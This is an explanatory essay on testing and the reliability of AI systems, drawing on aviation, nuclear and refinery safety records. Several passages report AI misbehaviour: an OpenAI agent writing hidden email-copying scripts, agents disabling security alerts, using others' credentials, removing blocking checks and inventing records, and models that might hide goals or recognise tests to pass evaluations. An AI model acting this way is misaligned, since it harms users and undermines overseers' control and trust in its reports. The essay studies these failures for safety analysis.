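The possible connection to AI is indirect. AI models had become very good at finding security flaws in old software, and companies were hurrying to install patches before attackers could use the same flaws. Forlini (2026) reports in *'A failure of implementation'* that a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner's team linked badly installed patches to the outages at the NSA and the banks. Forlini also cites a newspaper report that bank chiefs and the NSA had told Congress the same thing.

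Mother Jones' *It feels like everything is breaking, and it's not even hackers* (2026) found that officials had explicitly and publicly tied only one outage, at the NSA, to AI. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, said on television that the agency had been patching a flaw discovered with heavy help from AI.

| Outage | Public explanation | Does a hurried security patch explain it? |
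|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365, from 12 November | A problem during an earlier network upgrade, "not related to cyber or AI" | Microsoft's account points elsewhere |
| FAA systems, 13 November | Routers flooded the systems with data; underlying cause not announced | No public evidence |
| JPMorgan Chase, 16 November | A software bug in the bank's own hardware, unrelated to cybersecurity | Warner's office blames patches for the bank outages |
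| NSA internal network, 17 November | The agency cited routine maintenance; Clayton cited a security patch | Yes, by Clayton's account |

The NSA outage fits the conjecture well, if Clayton is right. The bank cases are uncertain. A patch can trigger a software bug, so JPMorgan's explanation and the one from Warner's office could both be true, but JPMorgan did not mention a patch in its statement. The biggest disruption of the week, the FAA failure that led airlines to cancel about 12,500 flights, has no demonstrated connection to AI or to patching.

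If we extended the conjecture to Microsoft too, because a network upgrade is meant to improve the service, it would also cover almost any maintenance and would no longer be very informative about safeguards in particular.

A rush to install patches could make serious outages much more frequent. Suppose a bank installs 200 patches a month, and one in 10,000 causes a serious outage. It can expect one such outage about every four years. If AI tools quadruple the number of patches, and hurried testing makes each one three times as likely to cause a serious outage, the bank can expect one about every four months, even though each patch may still be worth installing.

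The people Forlini interviewed disagree about how to see this. Amit Shah, who runs InstaLILY AI, calls it a failure of implementation, because the person who approves a patch often can't see which other systems it affects. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance says staff have too many patches to test each one fully, but he sees this as a phase companies have to go through. He compares it to closing a cracked bridge for repairs, which is disruptive but better than a collapse.

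The Cato Institute, a think tank that opposes heavy regulation of AI, also accepts that patches caused the bank and NSA outages but argues that patching may have prevented something bigger. That may well be true, but it is hard to check because nobody can count the attacks a patch prevented. Adams's finding that customers often did better to leave rare faults alone doesn't apply here, because the faults in his study appeared by chance, whereas attackers go looking for a security flaw as soon as they hear of it.

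### The agent that wrote email-copying scripts

The third case caused no harm. On 17 October 2026, during a training run at OpenAI, an internal research model was supposed to write a document about health and fitness priorities but ended up writing scripts that would secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised address. The scripts never ran and no email went out. OpenAI's automatic monitoring found the scripts, and the company published a report a month later.

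According to *Agent baut nach Compaction heimliche Mail-Kopie* (Cornelißen, 2026), the trouble seems to have started with compaction. When an agent's record of its work becomes too long for the model to process, the agent replaces it with a summary. The summary was accurate and still described the fitness document, but the agent began to look for a script about vehicle costs that nobody had mentioned. When it couldn't find the script, it assumed that a "colleague" had set up the computer afresh. It then started to build a helper program that would add a hidden recipient to any email about costs.

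OpenAI tentatively linked the behaviour to training against prompt injection. One plausible explanation is that this training shows a model many staged attacks, typically ones like an instruction to secretly forward somebody's email. A model that has lost track of its task might then reproduce the attack it was being trained to resist. If so, the case fits the idea behind Hochstein's conjecture, because a safety measure would have produced the dangerous behaviour.

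But compaction is a competing explanation, or at least a necessary part of this one, and it is meant to let agents work for longer, not to make them safer. The case was also a near miss in which another safeguard, monitoring, worked. And the training has large benefits to weigh against one odd episode, since GPT-6 Astra resists these attacks much better than its predecessor did.

OpenAI could test whether the training caused the behaviour by training two copies of a model, one with the staged attacks and one without, and having both compact their records many thousands of times. If the behaviour is rare enough, it might still not appear in either copy.

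## What testing can show about rare failures

If OpenAI reran the fitness-document task several thousand times and the model never wrote another email-copying script, the company would know that the behaviour is rare, but not whether it happens once in ten thousand runs or once in ten million. A clean record sets an upper limit on the failure rate only if the tests resemble real use.

### The rule of three

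As with repeated uses, the chance that n independent trials in a row all succeed is about e^(−np), where *p* is the failure rate per trial. The limit is the value of p at which a clean record would happen only 5% of the time:

e^(−np) = 0.05

np = −ln(0.05) ≈ 3

p ≈ 3/n

After n representative trials without a failure, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The 95% means that if the true rate were higher than 3/n, fewer than one tester in 20 would see no failures in n trials. It is not the probability that the rate is below 3/n. For 99% confidence the limit is 4.6/n, and a single failure during the trials raises the 95% limit to 4.7/n.

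An agent that broke no rules in the Princeton group's 130 attempts could still break one as often as once in every 43 attempts. The real limit is higher, because repeated runs of the same task aren't independent. To show that a failure happens less than once in a million uses, a developer needs about three million trials without that failure.

### Cars and flight software

In the RAND report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock applied this reasoning to self-driving cars. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars have no higher a death rate, a developer would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death.

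The table shows how much failure-free use the rule of three requires for this target and two others, assuming that 100 units run day and night and the cars average 25 miles per hour.

| What the tester wants to show | Failure-free use needed | Time with 100 units |
|---|---|---|
| No more than 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles | 3.9 million miles | About two months |
| No more than 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles | 275 million miles | 12.5 years |
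| No more than one failure per billion hours | 3 billion hours | 3,400 years |

These are minimum figures because they assume no fatal crashes. Real cars will have some, and estimating a rate from actual failures takes more data. The relative error of a count of x failures is about 1.96/√x at 95% confidence, so an estimate accurate to within 20% needs about 96 deaths. At the human rate, that means 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet.

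In the email discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a critic asked why the fleet should have only 100 cars. With 100,000 cars driving an hour a day, 250 days a year, the 8.8 billion miles would take 14 years. This is a fair objection to the 400-year estimate, but driving a fleet that large is no longer a test before release. If the cars were as dangerous as human drivers, they would kill about 96 people while the developer collected the data. In the same discussion, Strigini (2025) defended the RAND calculation as a straightforward statistical inference and stated its main assumption, that neither the system nor the way people use it changes in the meantime.

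Aircraft software would need far more testing. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour mission. At that rate, the average time between failures is ten billion hours. Ten thousand copies running continuously would take an average of 114 years to produce one failure, and a single failure would give only a rough estimate of the failure rate.

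Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, also checked whether engineers could reach the target faster by repairing faults and extrapolating the trend. They fitted a curve to data from six experimental programs. In one, the chance of failure per input had dropped from 98% to under 0.1% as engineers removed the first few faults. On the fitted curve, that program would meet the target after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd fault would take about 340,000 years of testing. For the other five programs, finding the last fault would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

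The one exception is a system that rarely receives inputs. If it receives one a month, and testers can try each input in a tenth of a second, they can reach the same target in 16 days. An autopilot handles ten or more inputs a second, so its testers can't save time this way. AI developers are better placed because they can run many test conversations at once. Their main problems are the cost of running millions of trials and the difficulty of making them realistic.

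### What a clean record predicts

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what engineers can conclude from a period without failures. A Bayesian calculation, which updates a starting belief with evidence, gives a simple answer. Suppose a tester begins by treating every failure rate λ as equally plausible and then sees T hours without a failure. High rates become less plausible in proportion to e^(−λT). Averaging the chance of another t clean hours over the rates that remain gives

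P(no failure in the next t hours) = T / (T + t)

If t equals T, the probability is one half, so a year without a failure supports only even odds of another. To have 99% confidence in a failure-free year, the tester first needs 99 years without a failure.

The result depends on the starting belief, which can draw on evidence besides testing. Engineers may know that the design is simple, have a mathematical proof that part of it is correct, or have years of experience with a similar system. In the simplest version of the calculation, such knowledge counts as extra hours of clean operation. With 10,000 hours of testing alone, the chance of another 100,000 clean hours is 9%. If the other evidence counts as 90,000 hours, the chance rises to 50%. But for a target of a billion hours, the other evidence would have to count as almost the whole billion, and nobody has a good way to check whether it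 should. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that combining sources of evidence raises the reliability that engineers can demonstrate, but not enough to meet such a target.

Strigini has since become more doubtful about the other evidence. In *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* (2025), he notes that expensive analyses claiming accidents are unlikely enough to authorise operation often turn out to be wrong, even when nobody has acted in bad faith. Ashmore is more hopeful. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014), he argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all, and that those who merely follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk.

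Repairs bring diminishing gains in reliability. In one project that Littlewood and Strigini examined, the average time between failures rose 3.7-fold between the 40th failure and the 130th, but total testing time rose almost twelvefold. After each repair, engineers need a long period of failure-free operation to rule out a new and worse fault, and an AI developer that replaces its model has to repeat most of that period.

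### Forecasting failures before they happen

All these calculations treat a test as a pass or a fail. A language model provides more information, because it assigns a probability to each possible output and samples from them at random. Two queries may both get harmless answers in a test, even though one produces a harmful answer once in a thousand tries and the other practically never does.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) used this information in a four-step method to predict failures that had not yet appeared in its tests.

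1. For each test query, estimate *p*, the chance that the model gives a bad output. If the bad output is one particular sentence, the researchers can calculate p directly from the probabilities the model assigns to each successive word. Otherwise they ask the same query many times and count.
2. Convert each p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which spreads out the very small probabilities.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, ln(share of queries scoring above ψ) = aψ + b. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record highs and lows, predicts roughly this shape for the top end of many distributions.
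4. Extend the line. In a deployment with n queries, the riskiest one should score about as high as the top 1/n of the distribution. Convert that score back into a probability.

On such a line, −ln p for the riskiest query shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. The table shows a made-up case in which it halves.

| Number of queries | Chance of a bad output from the riskiest query | Source |
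|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 million | Measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10 | Forecast |
| 1 million | About 1 in 3 | Forecast |

A developer who asked each of the 1,000 test queries once would almost certainly see no bad outputs. But a million queries would probably include at least one that produced a bad output about a third of the times it was asked.

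To check the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries asking for instructions for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used a small set of queries to forecast the value for the worst query in a larger set, then compared the forecast with the real value. When they used 900 queries to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten of the real value. Over a wider range of settings, with as few as 100 test queries, 72% were that close. The method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. Forecasts that are too low matter most for safety, since they could lead a developer to release a dangerous model.

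Besides misuse, such as requests for weapons instructions, the researchers tested something closer to an accident. They wrote 100,000 different sets of standing instructions, like those that might make a model a sales or medical assistant, and gave the model multiple-choice questions about gaining power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. Their forecasts of the highest chance of a misaligned answer were off by an average of 5 percentage points. The average error was 14 points when no test prompt had made the misaligned answer more likely than the alternative, which is when a forecast would be most useful. A model's answers to multiple-choice questions may also differ from what it does as an agent.

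The largest deployments in these experiments were about a thousand times the size of the test set. Companies handle billions of queries a day, so a forecast from 1,000 queries would have to extrapolate by a factor of a million or more, and nobody has checked whether the line stays straight that far. The fit also uses only ten points, so it depends on which queries happened to be in the test. Most importantly, Jones and colleagues assume that the test queries come from the same distribution as real ones, so their method accounts for a larger number of queries but not for a change in the kinds of queries people send.

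### Measuring very rare outputs

Asking the same query thousands of times takes a lot of computation, so Jones and colleagues relied mostly on the probability of a fixed sentence, which misses every other wording of the same answer. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to measure the chance of any harmful answer with less computation.

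A model that refuses a harmful request once may still comply if asked many times. The researchers first showed this by putting 313 harmful requests to five small models trained to refuse them. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each complied with 1.6% of the requests in their single most likely answers. When the researchers drew 10,000 answers to each request, Llama complied at least once with 74% of the requests and Qwen with 64%. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 18%.

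Their shortcut is importance sampling, an old technique for estimating rare events. The researchers alter the model's internal activity to make an unsafe version that gives harmful answers often. They draw k answers from this version and weight each harmful one by how much less likely the original model was to give it:

estimated chance = (1/k) × sum over harmful answers of (probability under the original model / probability under the unsafe version)

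Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries and the unsafe version does so half the time. Among 500 answers from the unsafe version, about 250 will be harmful, with an average weight of 0.0002. Those weights add up to about 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives the original model's correct rate of harmful answers, 0.0001. If the 500 answers came from the original model instead, there would be a 95% chance that none were harmful.

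The unsafe version must stay similar to the original. If it gives harmful answers that the original would almost never give, nearly all the weights are close to zero and the estimate depends on the few answers with large weights. Angell and colleagues therefore searched for how strongly to alter the model to get the steadiest estimates, and in some variants of the method they let the original model take over after the first few words. They matched the results of ordinary sampling with one-tenth to one-twentieth as many answers. The method also worked for flattery and invented facts, two kinds of failure that need no malicious user, and it reduced the number of answers needed most where these failures were rarest.

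The estimates were very sensitive to wording. The researchers had another model paraphrase each request 25 times without trying to trick the target model. For one request about spreading hatred of foreigners, Phi-4 had about a one-in-a-million chance of giving a harmful answer to the original wording and a 19% chance with the riskiest paraphrase. A developer who tests one wording therefore learns little about how the model will answer the next user, who will phrase the request differently.

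Estimates from many queries are more informative. Angell and colleagues used 30% of their paraphrased requests to predict the worst risks among the other 70%, and the predictions were accurate. But the second group was little more than twice the size of the first, so this was a much easier test than that of Jones and colleagues, who forecast risks across a hundred times as many queries. The method needs access to the model's internal workings and relies on another AI to decide which answers are harmful. The researchers have tried it only on single replies from models that don't reason before answering, so it is still unproven for agents that take hundreds of actions.

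### When tests do not resemble use

No amount of testing makes up for situations the tests leave out. Suppose the tests cover 99% of real use, and an agent fails once in 100 times in the remaining 1%. Its overall failure rate is then at least 1 in 10,000, even if it passes all of a billion tests.

Users constantly create new situations. They connect an agent to software its developer has never seen, or give it work that earlier models could not do. Tasks also get longer. OpenAI's tests missed new kinds of failure in its long-running model, and the company now says evaluations should match the mix and length of real tasks.

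A fix can also work on a test but fail elsewhere. Training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it misbehave more widely. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of April 2026* (2026) summarises research on three remedies for this problem. All three suppressed the misbehaviour on the standard test, but it returned when prompts resembled the original training material.

Tests can also mislead because of evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. A car's brakes work the same way on a test track as on a road, but a language model can notice signs of an artificial setting, such as an implausible company name or a suspiciously convenient password, and may act differently because of them. Suppose a model recognises 90% of tests and always behaves well when it does. If it passes 3,000 tests, only about 300 of them give evidence about its behaviour in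 real use. By the rule of three, they put the upper limit on its failure rate at one in 100, rather than the one in 1,000 that 3,000 unrecognised tests would give. If the model recognises every test, the results set no limit on its failure rate in real use.

HeadTopics' *OpenAIがAIの安全性測定方法を解説* describes an OpenAI chart in which newer and more capable models recognise tests more often on every measure. How this affects their behaviour is less clear. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models which often reason about being tested respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, the opposite of what OpenAI had expected. One possible reason is that a model might treat a warning in an obvious puzzle as part of the game. Models that did better in the test also tended to do better in real use, so the test was still useful for ranking them even though its failure rates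 didn't match those in real use.

That is reassuring about one behaviour, but it would be risky to assume that all the others follow the same pattern. Ignoring a warning is common enough to count in both tests and real-world use. For a failure that happens once in ten million uses, OpenAI has no real-world rate to compare with its test results.

### Fixed tests, monitoring and auditing

OpenAI published its article in December 2026 to explain how it combines three ways of measuring alignment.

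| Method | What it is good for | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed tests built from known failures | Comparing models and checking fixes | Failures nobody has thought of; behaviour that changes under test |
| Monitoring during training and internal use | Finding new failures in real work | Very rare events; anything the monitor doesn't recognise |
| Auditing by AI agents that try to provoke failures | Finding severe failures before they happen in use | How often the failures would occur in practice |

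Monitoring real use avoids the problem of unrealistic tests, but what it reveals depends on what people happen to ask for. In one case, OpenAI found that an agent had switched off security alerts because it thought a user's instruction not to send Slack messages covered automatic notifications. Few test designers would have thought to check for that. But OpenAI's own researchers are not typical users, and when a safeguard blocks an action, nobody learns what the agent would have done next.

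An auditing agent can change the task, watch the response and try again. OpenAI's auditors found models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked them, and inventing records to replace lost data without telling the user. The search is efficient because it ignores how likely each situation is, but this also means it can't produce a failure rate. RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI виявила сліпу зону безпеки ШІ* (2026) notes that the findings also depend on the auditors' methods, access and resources. An audit that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence of safety if the auditor is unskilled.

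OpenAI also simulates real work by having different models continue the same recorded conversations while another model imitates the tools' responses. This makes comparisons fairer, though errors in the imitation can still reveal that the conversation is a test.

Some evidence doesn't depend on how the model behaves. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes containment for models in training, with no live internet access and several barriers between the model and the outside world. The company has its strongest models try to break out. If the barriers hold, a failure does less damage however likely it is, although the barriers need testing too. OpenAI now also writes safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

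Outsiders are starting to check some of these claims. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in his blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in November 2026. Apollo will place six people at the company for four months. They will examine, among other things, whether training rewarded models for undermining safeguards, and whether monitors would detect a model planning to undermine them. Assessors can see training data and intermediate versions of a model, which test scores don't include. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but says it falls short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised.

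### How much Anthropic's assessment proves

The limits of testing are central to a dispute about Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic called both its best aligned model and its riskiest. Anthropic estimated that the risk was low because it judged that the model was unlikely to attempt serious sabotage and that monitoring and security would probably stop it if it did. The evidence for good alignment came from tests, internal use, checks of the training data and experience with earlier models.

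Anthropic acknowledged that it had not measured how well it detects training tasks that reward bad behaviour, and that it had missed some. It had also found errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes, and said that this standard of rigour would not be good enough for more capable models. It said that a model could, in principle, have harmful goals and hide them for months because it could not risk getting caught. Anthropic considered this very unlikely for models up to Opus 4.6, because they were not good enough at deception to avoid giving themselves away.

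Mowshowitz raised the same possibility in *Claude Mythos*, on his blog thezvi. He argued that a misaligned model could pass all of Anthropic's tests with a fairly simple strategy, if it arrived at that strategy unnoticed during training. He cited as support an exercise with a "model organism", a model that researchers deliberately train to be misaligned to see whether their tests catch it. He still accepted Anthropic's conclusion about Mythos Preview, because he thought a model would have to be much smarter to do this.

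The disagreement is thus mostly about how often a dangerous model would pass. Suppose one new model in 100 has a dangerous hidden goal, and all the others pass the assessment. If a model with such a goal is bad at hiding it and has a 10% chance of passing, a pass reduces the probability of a hidden goal from 1% to 0.1%. If it is good at hiding the goal and has a 90% chance of passing, the probability only falls to 0.9%.

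Researchers can try to measure that chance with model organisms, but these may be easier to catch than a model that became misaligned on its own. Anthropic also found that small changes to its normal training did not readily produce subtle, consistent misalignment. But that experiment used much weaker models, which Anthropic says greatly limits how far the result applies to Mythos Preview.

Independent tests lend the company some support. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, tested whether Mythos Preview and other models would sabotage safety research and found no case where a model started to do so unprompted. When the institute placed models partway through a sabotage attempt, it found the results worrying and said they needed close attention. In an earlier round of tests on three older Anthropic models, UK AISI also found no sabotage, but it warned that a sophisticated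 model might act only when confident of success and that its method could miss this.

Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems that may be misaligned, is more sceptical of such assurances. Its post *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, which focuses on Anthropic's models, describes careless work and exaggerated claims of success. Its author acknowledges that he sees more of this than most users would, because he often gives models very difficult tasks whose results are hard to check. In November 2026, Redwood Research also argued that Google DeepMind's safety reports on its Gemini 4 models do not show that the risk of losing control of the models is low.

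Careless work is very different from deliberate sabotage, so these observations don't contradict Anthropic's estimate, but they are relevant to the tests behind it. Automatic scoring works best on tasks whose answers are easy to check. If misalignment is concentrated in work that is hard to check, a falling failure rate on easily checked tasks is weak evidence about how common misalignment is.

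## What aviation, nuclear power and chemical plants show

AI developers cannot yet determine from tests whether everyday failures and disasters become rarer together, but older industries have decades of relevant records. Airlines reduced both kinds of failure. Nuclear accidents became less frequent, but three of them account for most of the cost. BP's Texas City refinery and the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig both had disasters despite low rates of minor injuries.

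### Fifty years of safer flying

MIT professor Arnold Barnett and former MIT student Jan Reig Torra calculated the chance that a passenger boarding a commercial flight anywhere in the world would die on it. Fortune (2025) gives their figures for the earliest period and the two latest, and MIT News gives those for the decades in between.

| Period | Risk of death per boarding |
|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 1 in 350,000 |
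| 1978–1987 | 1 in 750,000 |
| 1988–1997 | 1 in 1.3 million |
| 1998–2007 | 1 in 2.7 million |
| 2008–2017 | 1 in 7.9 million |
| 2018–2022 | 1 in 13.7 million |

The risk roughly halved every decade, and MIT News reports a 39-fold improvement over the whole period. Passenger numbers grew about tenfold between the early 1970s and 2019, more slowly than the risk fell, so fewer people died in total.

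Single-year figures are much less regular. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, counted 51 accidents in 38.7 million flights in 2025, or 1.32 per million. That rate was better than the year before but slightly worse than the five-year average of 1.27. Deaths on board rose from 244 to 394. Atlas Magazine's *IATA* (2026) attributes 67 deaths to a mid-air collision in Washington and 241 to the crash of an Air India jet, so two accidents caused more than three-quarters of the year's total.

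Part of the long decline in aviation's accident rate came from how the industry investigates accidents. International rules make prevention the only purpose of an investigation, and in the United States the investigators work for a separate agency that has no rules or products of its own to defend. AVweb's *IATA Reports Lower Accident Rate, Higher Fatalities In 2025* notes that IATA now worries about delays in these investigations, because airlines cannot act on unpublished findings.

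Airlines also learned to share reports of near misses. In December 1974, a TWA jet descended too early on its way to Washington and hit a mountain, killing 92 people. A United Airlines crew had nearly made the same mistake six weeks before. United had warned its own pilots but had no way to warn pilots at other airlines. Two years later, the American government started a confidential reporting system, run by NASA, which gives pilots some protection from penalties if they report their own mistakes.

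Repairs last because designs change slowly. When investigators find a fault in one aircraft, regulators can order a fix for every aircraft of that type, and the type may fly for another 30 years. Bishop and Bloomfield's ceiling on the failure rate works best in conditions close to these, with one design, long use and prompt repair. The damage from each accident is also limited, so the industry could continue after hundreds of fatal accidents and learn from them. The deadliest on record, a collision of two jumbo jets in Tenerife in 1977, killed 583 people.

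### The 737 MAX

Aircraft of the same type can share a fault, in which case their crashes are not independent events. Boeing's 737 MAX entered service in 2017, when nobody died on a commercial passenger jet anywhere in the world. Its engines were bigger and further forward than on earlier 737s, which changed how the plane handled in some steep manoeuvres. To compensate, Boeing added a program called MCAS that pushed the nose down automatically.

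MCAS relied on a single sensor. If that sensor wrongly indicated that the nose was too high, MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. Boeing left MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The company assumed that pilots would recognise the symptoms as an older, familiar fault and react within seconds, so it didn't class such a failure as catastrophic.

On 28 October 2018, the crew of a Lion Air flight had this failure and survived with help from an off-duty pilot in the cockpit, but they reported only some of the symptoms. The next day the same aircraft crashed with a different crew, killing all 189 people on board. The American regulator reminded pilots what to do and let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, although the regulator's own analysts estimated that without a fix the fleet could have about 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime. In March 2019, a second MAX crashed in Ethiopia,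 killing 157 people. Regulators then grounded the whole fleet of nearly 400 aircraft, and the American grounding lasted 20 months.

Both crashes fall in 2018–2022, the safest period in Barnett's series. By most estimates, the MAX had made between 500,000 and 700,000 flights by the second crash, which puts a passenger's risk of dying at very roughly one in 300,000 per boarding. That is slightly higher than the average risk in 1968–1977. Someone who read only the industry-wide figures would have had no reason to suspect that one new model was so much riskier than the average.

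### Reactors: predictions and accidents

Meltdowns are too rare for regulators to measure their rate by counting them, so the nuclear industry calculates it. Analysts list the events that could start an accident, such as a burst pipe or a power cut, and work out which safety systems would then have to fail before the fuel melted. They add up the probabilities of these sequences to get the core-damage frequency, the chance of a meltdown per reactor-year (one reactor operating for one year). The international guideline is no more than 1 in 10,000 for older plants and 1 in 100,000 for new ones.

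In *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power*, Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues (2018) compared such figures with about 15,000 reactor-years of commercial operation. Five reactors had melted down in that time: one at Three Mile Island in 1979, one at Chernobyl in 1986 and three at Fukushima in 2011. That is one per 3,000 reactor-years, with a 95% confidence interval of one in 1,000 to one in 10,000.

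The size of the prediction error depends on how one counts Fukushima, where one tsunami disabled all three reactors. The table shows the probability of a record at least as bad as the actual one, assuming that meltdowns are independent and the predicted rate is correct.

| Predicted core-damage frequency | Meltdowns expected | Chance of three or more | Chance of five or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.5 | 19% | 2% |
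| 1 in 100,000 | 0.15 | 0.05% | Under one in a million |

If Fukushima counts as one accident, the record is compatible with the guideline for older plants. It rules out an average of 1 in 100,000 for the reactors that have operated so far, but that is the standard for new reactors, and old ones should not have been expected to meet it. The American safety study of 1975, whose critics Kaplan and Garrick answered, allows a more direct comparison. According to a letter in Inference, it predicted one meltdown per 20,000 reactor-years, or 0.75 meltdowns in the whole period. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) makes the much stronger claim that predictions for accidents costing over a billion dollars are too low by a factor of about 100.

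Near misses provide more data than meltdowns do. When some safeguards fail, regulators can estimate how likely the event was to end in a meltdown. Fifty events that each had a 1% chance together count as half a meltdown, which over 5,000 reactor-years is a rate of 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year. With this method, Wheatley and colleagues found that the risk at American reactors fell about a hundredfold after Three Mile Island, to below 1 in 10,000 and possibly as low as 1 in 100,000. Plants had added training simulators, adopted new emergency instructions and made many technical changes. They also ran more dependably, producing about 60% of their full-power output in the 1980s and 80% to 90% since 2000.

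This is good evidence that everyday reliability and protection against disaster can improve together. But the method covers only dangers that appear in near misses and that analysts can model, and the American regulator's models missed 30% of the significant near misses between 2000 and 2010. For Japan, South Korea and India as a group, events connected with the 2011 tsunami account for about 90% of the estimated risk over the whole operating history, so an analyst in 2010 would have estimated about a tenth of the later figure. Ayoub and Sornette (2022), in *Comprehensive empirical assessment of nuclear power*, attribute 95% of the industry's risk to causes outside the system.

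### Fewer accidents, concentrated losses

*Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2015) analyzed 174 nuclear accidents since 1946. It found that accidents costing over $20 million became much rarer per reactor, with a sharp drop after Chernobyl. Since then the rate has stayed at about two or three a year for every 1,000 reactors. The median loss also fell, from $283 million before 1980 to $77 million afterwards.

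The largest losses did not shrink. After 1980 the tail of the loss distribution became much heavier, with an exponent of about 0.55, which makes the average loss infinite unless one assumes a largest possible accident. Fukushima alone caused nearly 60% of all the damage in the data. Wheatley and colleagues ask whether this reflects a wider pattern in which better safety systems suppress small accidents but lead to occasional larger ones.

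Their data does not establish such a trade-off. The changes after Three Mile Island were most thorough in the United States. The two largest losses happened elsewhere, at a Soviet reactor with design weaknesses that modern ones lack and at a Japanese plant flooded by a tsunami. It is hard to see how safer American control rooms could have made either accident worse. The record supports the weaker conclusion that an industry can have fewer and smaller ordinary accidents for decades and still have very large ones.

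The numbers also have problems. The researchers found accidents by searching English-language sources for keywords, and they acknowledge that more complete reporting after Three Mile Island may explain some of the change. The cost of the biggest accidents is uncertain too. The 2015 version of the study implies losses of about $30 billion for Chernobyl and $166 billion for Fukushima, but the University of Sussex, describing a later version, gives $425 billion for the two together. Felder (2009), in *A critical assessment of energy accident studies*, had already urged researchers to publish their databases and define economic damage more precisely.

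Wheatley and new co-authors later replaced the data. *Open Comprehensive Nuclear Events Database* (Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues, 2018) describes a collection of 870 civilian events, over 90% of them with official sources, and calls it "of much higher quality" than the earlier one. The losses are just as concentrated, with Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima making up about 80% of the total. However, most of the cost of Three Mile Island is the $100 billion to $200 billion that the industry spent on making other reactors safer.

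The new database also shows how often a warning came before a major accident. In 1977, a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, an American plant, as one did at Three Mile Island two years later. In 1975, a Chernobyl-type reactor in Leningrad suffered fuel damage and leaked radiation for a month. In December 1999, more than 11 years before Fukushima, a storm flooded part of the French plant at Blayais, and France then strengthened its rules on flood protection. After Chernobyl, plant operators founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators to exchange such experience (WANO, 2026). Even so, companies do not have to share information about thousands of minor events with anyone outside the company.

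### Heinrich's ratio

In the 1930s Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurer, studied accident reports and proposed a ratio that many safety managers still learn. *How Metaphors of Organizational Accidents and Their Graphical Representations Can Guide* gives the ratio as 300 accidents without injury and 29 minor injuries for every major injury. People usually draw this as a triangle with the major injury at the top.

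The triangle has encouraged a strategy of reducing minor accidents and expecting major ones to decline with them. This works only if both kinds have the same causes. A constant ratio between them in the past isn't enough, because the ratio will change if a company removes only the causes of minor accidents. If most minor injuries come from slippery stairs and most deaths from explosions, better handrails can greatly reduce injuries while leaving workers no safer from explosions.

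American workplaces followed roughly this pattern, with injuries falling much faster than deaths. EHS Today's *New Campbell Institute Report Reinvents Safety Triangle* reports that recorded injuries fell from 8.5 per 200,000 working hours in 1993 to 3.0 in 2016, while deaths in 2016, at 5,190, were the highest in eight years. This overstates the contrast because it compares a rate with a raw count. About 6,300 workers died in 1993, when the workforce was smaller, so the death rate also fell.

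### Texas City and Deepwater Horizon

On 23 March 2005, workers at BP's refinery in Texas City, near Houston, were restarting a unit after maintenance and pumped far too much liquid into a tall tower. The tower's level gauge measured only the bottom few metres and showed the level falling. Flammable liquid shot out of an old vent stack, and its vapour exploded. The explosion killed 15 people working in or near temporary offices beside the unit and injured 180 others.

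The year before, the refinery had recorded the lowest injury rate in its history. The US Chemical Safety Board found many warning signs that this rate didn't reflect. In most of the tower's start-ups over the previous five years, the liquid had risen too high. Three workers had died in separate accidents in 2004 alone. BP had cut spending on maintenance and training. A panel led by former secretary of state James Baker concluded that the company had mistaken its improving injury rate for evidence that its refineries were under control.

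Five years later, BP was drilling a well in the Gulf of Mexico from the Deepwater Horizon, a rig owned by the contractor Transocean. On 20 April 2010, managers from both companies were visiting, partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without an injury that kept anyone off work for a day. That evening the crew tested whether the well was sealed. The pressure readings were wrong for a sealed well, but the crew found an explanation for them and carried on. Gas came up the well and exploded. Eleven people died, oil flowed into the sea for 87 days, and the accident eventually cost BP more than $60 billion.

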